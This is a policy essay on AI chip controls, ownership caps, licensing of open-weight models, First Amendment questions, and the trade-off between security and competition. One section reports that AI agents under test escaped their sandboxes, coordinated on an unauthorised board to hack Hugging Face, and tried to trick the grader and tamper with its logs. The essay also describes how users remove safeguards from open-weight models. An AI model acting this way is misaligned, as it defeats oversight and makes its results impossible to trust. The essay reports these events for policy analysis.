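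Huizenga's version wouldn't direct the department to apply these requirements to chips in the United States or to chips that aren't meant for data centers, so it would place no requirements on an American with a gaming card. It could still affect competition abroad, because American companies could meet the requirements with signed statements that they still control their chips, while a foreign cloud company would first have to persuade the department that it was reliable or accept a different kind of check.

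Congress may soon enact some version of the chip bills. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the defense bill before Congress the following week included language from the Chip Security Act.

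### Usage limits built into chips

A location check can tell officials that a chip is missing, but whoever has it can still use it. Foster therefore also wanted rules to stop chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls, Reuters reported before he introduced his bill. A smuggled chip would then be worth very little, which would remove most of the reason to smuggle it.

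Sastry and colleagues describe limits that depend on how a chip is used. A manufacturer could restrict how many other chips each chip can exchange data with at high speed, which would hinder large training runs more than small ones. Chips could also be designed to block a risky training run until several parties approve it, so that no company or government could start one alone.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) would combine such hardware with international law. Chips would report how much computation they had done both to their custodian and directly to an international agency. Governments would agree on a legal limit on computation, which the agency could lower as algorithms improved.

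Nvidia can decline to sell chips to a company today, but it generally has no say over them after a sale. If domestic controls required chips to be regularly authorized, whoever issued the authorization could stop owners from using their chips. If Nvidia issued it, the company would gain power over every cloud company and developer that used its products. If a government issued it, an official could remotely shut down the computers of a critic or a disfavored developer. An attacker who stole the authorization keys might be able to disable thousands of data centers at once.

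None of this is law. Huizenga's amendment says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism," which would turn a chip off or confine it to an area. The department would have no duty under the amendment to require one, but it wouldn't clearly be barred from doing so, because the amendment also preserves its other enforcement powers.

### Ownership caps

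The most detailed proposal for a cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. Any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s (a TPP above 253,184 or more than 1,280 GB of memory) would have to be in a facility that international inspectors could monitor.

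Private companies could still own the chips, but they would have to register them, update the registration at least every 90 days, and get approval before moving them. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a larger data center and use them remotely. Governments would also have to keep the number of sites low enough for inspectors to monitor them all. These rules would probably help hyperscalers, which already own large sites and could rent space to owners who had to move their chips.

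The treaty would also prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require both US and Chinese inspectors to approve those above 10²². Developers could keep using existing models, including many trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. The leading companies would therefore keep products that newcomers could not lawfully match by training with as much computation, though existing open-weight models would still provide some competition.

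The case for such a strict cap depends on how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence built with present methods could kill everyone, and that nobody knows how to make it safe. If they're right, one unmonitored project anywhere could defeat the agreement, and a more concentrated cloud market would be a minor harm by comparison. Someone who thinks the danger is remote, or that small clusters can't create it, has much less reason to accept the cap.

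They chose 16 H100s partly to spare hobbyists. Those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals owned that many. Running at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, the 16 chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. By the same calculation, one GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, would take nearly a year to reach 10²².

According to the draft, the cap might have to fall to 8 H100s. The head of the treaty's technical body could change the cap immediately in response to a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it.

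### The hardware needed for local use

A person who wants to run an open-weight model at home mostly needs memory. All the model's parameters should fit in memory that the processor can read quickly, and the amount required is easy to calculate:

memory in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often train models with 16 bits per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 GB. Users can reduce this to 35 GB by rounding each parameter to 4 bits, usually with a modest loss of quality. A model with a trillion parameters takes 500 GB at 4 bits.

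The table reserves a fifth of the memory for the conversation and the computer's other software. The prices are US launch prices, and many buyers have paid more because memory prices rose sharply from late 2025.

| Hardware | Memory | Launch price | Largest model at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce RTX 4090 gaming card (2022) | 24 GB | $1,599 | 38 billion parameters |
| GeForce RTX 5090 gaming card (2025) | 32 GB | $1,999 | 51 billion |
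| Nvidia DGX Spark desktop computer (2025) | 128 GB | $3,999 | 205 billion |
| Apple Mac Studio with the most memory (2025) | 512 GB | $9,499 | 819 billion |
| Server with eight H100s | 640 GB | about $250,000 for the chips | 1,024 billion |

Two RTX 4090s can therefore hold a 70-billion-parameter model and two of these Mac Studios can hold a trillion-parameter model, and a small office can afford either pair.

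Speed depends mainly on how fast the computer can read its memory, because it must read every parameter the model uses for a token to produce that token. The Mac Studio reads up to 819 GB per second, so it can produce at most about 23 tokens per second with a 35 GB model. Many very large models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, has a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion at a time, or 16 GB at 4 bits per parameter. A desktop computer with enough memory can therefore run Kimi K2 at a useful speed, even though it is far too slow to train the model.

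Total processing performance (TPP) is a poor guide to how large a model a device can hold, because it measures arithmetic performance, not memory. The DGX Spark has a TPP of about 2,000, compared with about 5,285 for the RTX 4090, but it can hold a model five times as large.

### Who would be caught

| Limit | TPP | RTX 4090s needed to reach it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export line | 4,800 | 1 | License to ship to some countries |
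| Draft treaty | 253,184 | 48 | Monitoring of the chips, wherever they are |
| November 2026 export rule | 12 million | 2,271 | License for some data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | about 800 million | about 151,000 | Report to the US government |

None of the four limits currently applies to Americans who run models at home. The export threshold does cover the RTX 4090, because the rules exempt gaming cards only if their TPP is below 4,800. A shop needs a license to send the card to China, but not to sell it within the United States. If Congress copied that threshold into a domestic licensing law without exempting gaming cards, the law would require a license for the RTX 4090, a $1,599 card from 2022. Neither the Chip Security Act nor the AI OVERWATCH Act would do this.

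The draft treaty would affect very few individuals. If chips were judged only by speed, it would apply to a person who had at least 48 RTX 4090s, which together cost about $77,000 at launch. It would affect universities, hospitals and small AI companies much more often. A hospital with three eight-chip H100 servers on site would exceed the cap and have to accept inspectors or move the servers elsewhere.

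The memory limit is stricter for some local users than the $500,000 figure suggests. Three Mac Studios with 512 GB each, which cost about $28,500 in total at launch, exceed it with 1,536 GB. Eleven DGX Sparks, at about $44,000, also exceed it. If the cap fell to 8 H100s, the memory limit would be 640 GB, and two Mac Studios, which can together run a trillion-parameter model, would exceed it. An internet café with 48 RTX 4090s in its gaming computers might be covered too, since the definition includes chips in the same place. The treaty doesn't yet define an AI chip exactly, so negotiators could still exclude these cases.

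Like a fixed training threshold, a fixed ownership cap would tighten over time. If prices fell by 30 percent a year, hardware that costs $500,000 today would cost about $84,000 after five years and $14,000 after ten. The fall won't be steady, as the recent rise in memory prices shows, but a cap that affects a university department today could eventually affect a family that buys a good computer.

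Officials could raise the compute cap to keep hobbyists exempt, but better algorithms would give them a reason not to, because the same amount of compute could then do more harm. A cap can exempt home users permanently only if the compute they can afford never becomes enough to do serious harm.

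## Restrictions on publishing open-weight models

Someone with a powerful enough computer still needs a model to run on it, so local use depends on developers' freedom to publish weights. No American law restricts that freedom. But by the autumn of 2026, companies, lawyers and members of Congress were arguing over whether the best open-weight models, most of which came from China, were becoming too dangerous to publish.

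### Why a license is harder on open weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't take them back, and users can bypass the safeguards built into the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares rules in the EU, the United States, China and Britain, argues that current rules are not ready for these risks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) says that a developer can't watch for harmful uses when a model runs on other people's hardware. An official who licenses an open-weight model therefore can't fully undo a mistaken decision after the weights are published.

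This makes refusal more likely even if the official has nothing against open models. Let *B* be the benefit of a release, *p* the chance that the model turns out to be dangerous, and *H* the harm it would then do if nobody could withdraw it. If the model is closed, the provider can withdraw it early, which limits the harm to a share *k* of *H*. The official should approve

an open release if *B* > *p* × *H*, and a closed release if *B* > *p* × *k* × *H*

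Suppose the benefit is $100 million, the chance of danger is 1 percent, the harm is $50 billion and early withdrawal prevents nine-tenths of it. The expected harm is $500 million for the open release and $50 million for the closed one, so the official approves the closed version and refuses the open version of the same model. Open release probably brings larger benefits because more people can use the model, but here they would have to be five times as large to change the answer. (The difference shrinks if thieves could steal the closed model's weights, or if attackers would do most of the damage before the provider noticed.)

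Open-weight developers may also have no sales revenue to pay for the application. If a university lab spends $5 million to train a model it will give away, a $2 million application raises its costs by 40 percent. A company with $200 million in sales from a closed model would spend 1 percent of its revenue on the same application. Meta, Nvidia and Alibaba publish weights but could also afford it, because they make their money from other products. An expensive license would leave open publication mostly to large companies.

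### From the developer to the local user

Suppose Congress required a license to publish the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and barred companies from selling services based on an unlicensed one. The effects would depend on whether officials refused the license at the start or revoked it later.

| | License refused | License revoked a year after publication |
|---|---|---|
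| Developer | Keeps the weights private and perhaps sells access to the model | Takes down its download page, but other people's copies remain |
| Hosting company | Can't offer the model | Has to stop serving the model and all versions of it |
| Business that fine-tunes the model | Starts from another model | Has to rebuild its product on a licensed model |
| Local user | Uses a weaker model or pays for a service | Keeps a working copy |

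Companies that run open-weight models on their own servers for customers would have to find out which model each modified version came from, which would be easier for Amazon than for a small host. For a business that fine-tunes a restricted model, the main burden would be rebuilding with a different one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says replacing a model built into a company's products can take months.

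A revocation would mostly affect law-abiding companies, because local users and criminals with private copies would hardly notice it. To stop either group, the law would have to ban possession of the model file, and the police would have to search people's computers for it.

### How open weights hold down prices

Any company with enough servers can offer an open-weight model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, an October 2026 policy proposal, explains that Amazon, Microsoft and specialist hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks can all sell access to the same model, which pushes its price toward the cost of running it. None of them has to recover the cost of training.

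This also limits what closed developers can charge. A customer will pay at most the price of the open model plus what the closed model's advantages are worth to them. For example, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in the summer of 2026, beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on several coding and agent benchmarks at roughly 40 percent lower cost, according to Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*.

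A job that costs $10 on a closed model would therefore cost about $6 on K3, and customers would stay with the closed model only if its advantages were worth at least $4 to them. If a ban removed K3 and the next-cheapest model of the same quality cost $9, the closed developer could charge those customers up to $13.

Most of this pressure comes from hosting companies, because few people can run the largest models themselves. K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would take up 1,400 GB even at 4 bits per parameter. Smaller open-weight models put pressure on the prices of simpler services because many more people can run them at home.

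The market data suggest that this pressure has limits. In the research that Brookings cited, closed models accounted for 80 percent of use and 96 percent of revenue, so they earned about six times as much per unit of use as open models. Many customers evidently still pay extra for better quality, support or convenience.

These figures may understate the use of open weights, because downloading a model involves no sale and often leaves no record. The House Homeland Security Committee finds that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. Its investigators requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that companies adopt these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones.

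Open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in hacking ability. In September, an American developer reported that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released five months earlier.

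A review that applied only to open releases would lengthen this gap. If open models trail by five months and the review takes three, the leading closed developer has eight months without a comparable open competitor, 60 percent longer than without the review. The estimates cover only hacking, so the gap may differ for writing or customer service.

### Chinese models and open models

Hedlin's examples of the most capable open-weight models are GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all of which are Chinese. A US ban on Chinese models would therefore cover the best open-weight ones, and a US ban on open-weight models above some level of capability would mostly cover Chinese ones. Either way, American customers would lose the free models that compete most closely with OpenAI and Anthropic.

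A license that applied only to American developers would have nearly the opposite effect. Chinese companies would keep publishing, while an American university or start-up would have to wait for a license. The rule would do little for security, because the strongest open models would still be available, and it would make American customers more dependent on China. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, would avoid this by requiring the same safety testing for all models, whatever their country of origin.

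China has its own reasons for supporting open models. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a national strategy of open development and rapid deployment, shaped partly by American chip controls. IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* notes that when China publishes the weights, other countries pay for the computing. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) describes the aim as giving the model away and then selling the technology around it.

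The House Homeland Security Committee compares this to Huawei's cheap telecommunications equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion program to remove. It says Chinese developers are running large losses, supported by state funds and subsidized computing, and that some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Prices could rise once customers depend on these models. But unlike a customer of a closed service, a company that has downloaded a model can usually keep running that version under the old terms, which limits how much a developer can gain by raising prices later.

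The Chinese government may restrict open-weight models before the American government does. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for openness. The draft is milder than that title suggests. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it would exempt technology already in the public domain and simplify licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls these licenses automatic.

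The draft is stricter about hacking. It would prohibit exporting technology for generating malicious code and restrict exporting technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). A good general-purpose model can do both, so officials could use these controls to hold back nearly any frontier model. If they did, American developers would face less price competition even if American law didn't change.

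### The law in early December 2026

The EU's AI Act is the main law that treats open-weight models differently from proprietary ones. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) calls it a notable exception, since many other legal frameworks do not yet make this distinction. The Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The developer must also keep technical documentation for regulators and give information about the model to companies that build on it, unless it releases the model under a free and open-source license and publishes the weights and basic information about the design.

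The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk," and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does. Developers of these models have to test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft, whether the weights are open or closed. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

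Under the European Commission's guidelines, a license doesn't count as open-source if it requires large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, so some of the new Chinese licenses probably don't qualify. A business that fine-tunes a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. People who run a model at home for purely personal purposes have no duties as users under the EU AI Act.

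*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) finds gaps in how the Act and its code of practice handle cyberattacks that use open weights. For example, a developer can report an attack only if it learns about it, and a criminal who runs the model privately won't disclose the attack.

The United States came closest to a rule on weights in January 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule required a license to export the weights of some closed models. The rule exempted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the Commerce Department's reason, which was that the benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks." "Currently" left open the possibility of restricting published weights later, but the government never enforced the rule. The administration's August 2026 review framework excludes American open-weight models for now.

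In October 2026, the administration barred federal civilian agencies from buying or using DeepSeek's products and services. The order doesn't stop private companies or individuals from using DeepSeek's models. China's government called the order an abuse of national security, according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

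| Measure | Status | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU open-source exemption | Law | Less paperwork for qualifying models without systemic risk |
| US order on DeepSeek | In force since October 2026 | Federal civilian agencies can't use its products |
| China's registration of some technology exports | In force since October 16, 2026, until the final rules | DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered for open release abroad |
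| China's new export controls | Draft; comments closed November 15 | Automatic licenses for open-source releases, stricter rules for hacking technology |
| FRONTIER Act and S. 2938 | Bills in Congress | Publication could require a report or participation in government tests |
| US blacklisting of more Chinese developers | Rumor; no action by mid-October | Would depend on the terms |

The rumor concerned the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist. American developers accuse Chinese ones of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. As of mid-October, the government had not blacklisted anyone for this, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A listing might change little for users, since it mainly restricts exports *to* a company. Zhipu, for example, is already on the list, and anyone can download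 its newest model.

The House Homeland Security Committee's recommendations, published on November 20, have headings such as "Build the American Alternative" and "Know What Is Running," which suggest support for American open models and disclosure more than a general ban. The White House has said little. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found no mention of open weights in the White House's 24-page technology strategy from August.

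### What a ban could control

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would cover and whether a government could enforce it. It could apply to publishing a model, hosting it, using it in a business or having a copy. A ban on publishing would be effective against domestic companies. But foreign developers could ignore it, and volunteers could copy the model to servers abroad, much as developers outside the United States kept publishing encryption software in the 1990s.

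A ban on hosting would be easier to enforce because most large cloud companies are American and have a lot to lose by breaking it. It would also do the most harm to competition, since hosts sell cheap access to models whose weights are free. A large bank could still run the model on its own servers, but a small business without the staff to do that would have to go back to a closed provider.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of these models, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious one, since hosting models also requires many of them. Another is the period before release. An August article in Just Security is more skeptical, conceding that controls can gain time but arguing that they can no longer determine which country leads in AI when people around the world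 share and adapt open models.

A ban would also affect other governments. A CNAS index covers 50 government-backed language model projects outside the United States and China, 40 of which disclose how they build their models. Of those 40, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, 19 start from an existing open-weight model and four others do so for part of their work. These governments want to depend less on foreign companies, which would be harder if Washington or Beijing stopped new releases. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that relying uncritically on Chinese weights only replaces one dependency with another.

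### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment's protection of free speech makes it especially hard for the American government to require permission before someone publishes, a requirement lawyers call a prior restraint. It is unclear whether the First Amendment protects model weights, because the closest court cases are about encryption.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. According to an article in Lawfare, an online legal publication, he needed the State Department's permission and didn't get it for either. He sued, and a federal district court ruled that both the paper and the program's source code were speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a final ruling.

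In 2000, another appeals court reached a similar conclusion in a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online for his students. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges should also consider what the code does when they weigh the government's interests. *The Open Weight Paradox* says restrictions on publishing code face strict scrutiny, the toughest constitutional test, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and use the narrowest possible rule. The Junger decision, however, pointed to a more lenient test.

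A programmer can learn an idea by reading source code, but nobody can learn much by reading the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. Partly for this reason, the article that recounts Bernstein's case argues that weights are generally not protected speech. Another article in Lawfare argues instead that language models are made from human expression and have a clear claim to full protection. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) also relies on the public's right to receive information, which would give people who run models locally a claim of their own.

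Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights, yet they describe a restriction on open release as a prior restraint. This concession is useful because Scher favors strict international limits on AI and would like such restrictions to survive in court. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* finds the free-speech objection to California's SB 1047 quite weak.

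Congress could create a licensing system for model weights before courts decide whether weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any such system should include First Amendment protections even if weights are not speech. The Supreme Court described such protections in a 1965 film censorship case, saying that the censor must decide quickly, a court must promptly review the decision, and the government must prove that its refusal is justified. A deadline and a quick appeal would also spare small developers much of the cost of an open-ended review.

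### Whether removed safeguards add risk

Users can remove safeguards from open weights by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it answers harmful requests, or by finding and suppressing the internal pattern that accompanies a refusal. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost at a few thousand dollars in computing for Zhipu's newest model. Users only have to do this once, and can then give the altered model to other people.

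The danger an open-weight model adds depends on what else attackers could use. The first open model at each new level of capability adds the most, and another adds little if an equally capable model without safeguards is already public. Attackers can also trick closed models, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, but Anthropic could train a filter against that technique and install it for all users, whereas nobody can install a filter on every copy of an open-weight model.

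In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is good evidence that criminals use open-weight models in serious attacks, but it doesn't show that the attacker would have failed with a closed model or an older open one.

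Delaying a model's release can be useful even if it can't keep a capability secret forever. The five months between Mythos Preview and a comparable open-weight model gave defenders time to find and fix flaws, and a longer gap would have given them more. But an American license can't lengthen the gap if the next such model comes from China. Özcan writes in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that without better standards, each new open-weight model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public".

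*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of release that depend on how safe a developer can show its model to be. For open weights, testers should first try to remove the safeguards, because attackers will try to do the same. OpenAI did this before it published its gpt-oss models in 2025. It fine-tuned them to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and found they were still less capable than its closed o3 model. This kind of test measures added risk fairly directly, but few small developers could afford to do it as thoroughly as OpenAI.

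### Who benefits from exemptions

In the summer of 2026, technology companies published an open letter defending open weights. The text Microsoft (2026) posted says open weights encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they use. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that the letter asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" and that OpenAI and Google signed within a day. Anthropic and Amazon had not signed by then. According to *Responsibility follows control*, more than 230 companies and organizations eventually signed.

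Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models. Dario Amodei denied this, as *Responsibility follows control* also reports. He wrote that open-weight models benefit the public as long as they lack dangerous capabilities, but that the law should require safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, whether or not its weights are open. Open models would probably fail these tests more often because nobody can withdraw them, and Anthropic would then have fewer competitors. Anthropic therefore has a commercial interest in such a rule, though this doesn't show that the testing is unnecessary.

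Several signers had commercial interests of their own. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, and Microsoft rents out servers. If a customer with $100 to spend on AI pays a model developer $60, $40 is left for computing. If the model is free, all $100 can go to companies like Nvidia and Microsoft. An exemption for open weights could therefore increase competition among models while sending more money to the chip and cloud markets, which are already concentrated.

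Still, anyone can use a published model, whatever its developer's motives. A small host can compete with Microsoft by offering the same weights, and a start-up can build on them without training its own model. Running the models takes skilled staff, as theCUBE Research points out, so some of the benefit goes to companies that run them for paying customers.

The EU's exemption gives large companies little unfair help, since it excludes their most powerful models. It also does little for small developers, because the paperwork it removes costs far less than training. An exemption without that limit would be riskier, because a company with a dangerous model could escape review by publishing the weights, the only form of release that nobody can undo.

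The Manhattan Institute proposes using competition law to get more American models published. The leading labs want Congress to protect them from antitrust lawsuits when they cooperate against security threats, including distillation. Under the proposal, labs that accept this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk tests. The leading labs keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation.

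The schedule would determine whether this helped customers. If the labs published models 12 months behind their best while Chinese models were five months behind, many customers would still choose the Chinese models. A four-month schedule would be competitive, but a lab might then prefer to give up the antitrust protection. Congress would also have to decide what happens when a model fails its risk test. If the lab kept its protection, it could cooperate with its competitors without publishing anything in return.

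## Weighing security against competition in the design of controls

Someone can accept that AI controls reduce competition and still want them. The security argument for tolerating some market concentration has four premises: some capabilities are dangerous if many people have them, officials can inspect a few developers more easily than many, competition makes developers less careful, and economies of scale would leave only a few developers anyway.

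### Dangerous capabilities in many hands

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a prominent defender of controls on dangerous AI capabilities. In June 2026, he argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing much faster than political institutions could respond. He wanted mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that criminals and intelligence services around the world may soon have hacking abilities like those of Mythos and GPT-5.6.

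The number of users matters because attackers are rare. If one user in 100,000 would use a model for a serious attack, a developer that admits 1,000 users will probably have no attackers among them, while one that admits 10 million will have about 100. This is a reason to limit who can use the model, but it has little bearing on how many developers there should be, because one developer with 10 million users has as many potential attackers as ten developers with a million each.

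Defenders of concentration can reply that attackers will look for the developer with the weakest safeguards. If each developer has a 90 percent chance of keeping its safeguards intact for a year, the chance that all of them succeed is 73 percent with three developers but only 35 percent with ten. This is a real advantage of a small market, but a minimum standard could provide the same protection without removing competitors. If the standard raised each developer's chance to 97 percent, ten developers would be about as safe as three without it. Neither approach would bind developers in China.

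### Inspection and the Hugging Face break-in

Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating AI through its hardware partly because few companies supply the chips. Similar reasoning applies to developers, since an agency with 30 skilled inspectors could assign ten to each of three developers but only one to each of thirty. However, the most serious known accident with AI agents happened at one of the developers that would remain in a concentrated market.

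In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer, on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how the agents coordinated the hack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorized.

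Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, summarizes the findings in a post of the same title. About 1,200 agents used the board between July 7 and July 13, although each was supposed to be working in its own sandbox, a closed-off test environment. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on the whole test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheats, and also tried to tamper with its logs. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026).

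The direct damage was small. Amodei (2026) acknowledges this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but he fears that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast comes from a competitor of OpenAI, though he also says that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

METR's investigation at OpenAI shows that having few developers doesn't by itself make them easy to inspect. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, and OpenAI decided which dates counted as part of the incident. METR says that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. But The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation needs much more access, including the ability to run the models, interview staff and search the training data. Outsiders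 will get that access reliably only if a law requires it, however many developers there are.

It is also unclear whether fewer developers would mean fewer accidents. Three well-inspected companies are probably safer than ten if the risk depends mostly on each company's procedures, but not if it depends on how many capable agents are running and the three run as many as the ten would have. The July incident is consistent with either view, but the agents' ability to help each other suggests that running many of them in one place adds a further danger.

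Whether the break-in is an argument for licensing depends on what the license covers. A license to release models wouldn't have prevented it, because the agents were still in internal testing. Nor would a license based on reputation, because OpenAI would easily have qualified. The incident supports stricter rules for internal use at the frontier, such as requiring that outside evaluators can see tests while they run. It also weakens the case for exempting developers on the basis of low revenue alone, because a start-up with billions of dollars in funding and few customers could run just as many agents.

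OpenAI took some action without a law. Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, OpenAI said its agents had escaped a sandbox again and that it was pausing training a second time.

### Rivalry and caution

Many people inside the leading companies believe that competition makes them less careful. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case it became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also warns of a race to the bottom on safety.

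The problem resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly but both would do better if they cooperated. The table gives invented profits for each developer, in billions of dollars.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 3, B earns 12 |
| A races | A earns 12, B earns 3 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

A and B each earn more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and earn 6, although each would have earned 10 if neither had raced. Reducing the market from ten developers to two doesn't solve this, because the dilemma arises with only two. A monopoly would solve it at home, but the monopolist would still face foreign competitors.

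A rule that applies to every developer could solve the racing problem without removing any of them. If racing carried a $4 billion fine, A would earn $8 billion by racing against a slow competitor and $2 billion by racing against a fast one, less than it would earn by slowing down in either case. Officials would still have to detect racing, which is easier with fewer developers, so the case for concentration as a way to reduce racing depends largely on its making inspection easier.

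Competition can also make companies more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "race to the top" in which he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. This is an executive's flattering account of his own company, but the mechanism is plausible. It works only if employees can choose between companies.

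### Concentration that would happen anyway

The OECD expects the structural risks to competition in AI to grow, mostly because of high entry costs. But economies of scale may not be the only cause of concentration. Brookings argues that large companies also use preferential access to computing, bundling and long contracts to keep others out, and competition authorities can act against those practices. A license that excludes a fourth developer may therefore do more harm than it would in a market that could support only three.

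If economies of scale leave only a few developers, losing one more does greater harm than it would in a crowded market. In the entry model with *a* − *c* at 100, the price exceeds the unit cost by 100/(*n* + 1). Going from five firms to four raises that margin from 16.7 to 20, going from three to two raises it from 25 to 33.3, and going from two to one raises it to 50. The harm would be temporary if the excluded firm was about to fail anyway, but officials can rarely know that in advance. The scale argument is therefore more a reason to be careful with licenses than to worry less about them.

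### Power, dependence and captured regulators

A security policy that leaves only three developers also gives them a lot of power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic, whose chief executive wants to slow the race, is winning it and preparing to go public.

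Government oversight can limit that power, but a government can also pressure three companies more easily than thirty. The June 2026 order against Anthropic took two leading models offline within hours. In a market with three developers, similar orders could leave a critic of the government with no capable model, unless they had a copy of an open-weight one.

Depending on a few AI systems makes each failure larger. Suppose ten developers serve equal shares of a country's hospitals and a flaw forces one developer to take its model offline. A tenth of the hospitals lose service, and the other nine developers can replace it if each expands by about 11 percent. With only two developers, half the hospitals would lose service and the remaining developer would have to double its capacity. Larger developers might have fewer flaws because they can afford better security, but one outage could still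 be much worse.

Critics also fear that captured regulators would deliver neither safety nor competition. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article, compares AI licensing to letting brand-name drug makers design an approval process so costly that generic drugs never reach the market. For example, a license that required a long application but no inspection of internal tests would burden start-ups and do nothing to prevent another Hugging Face incident.

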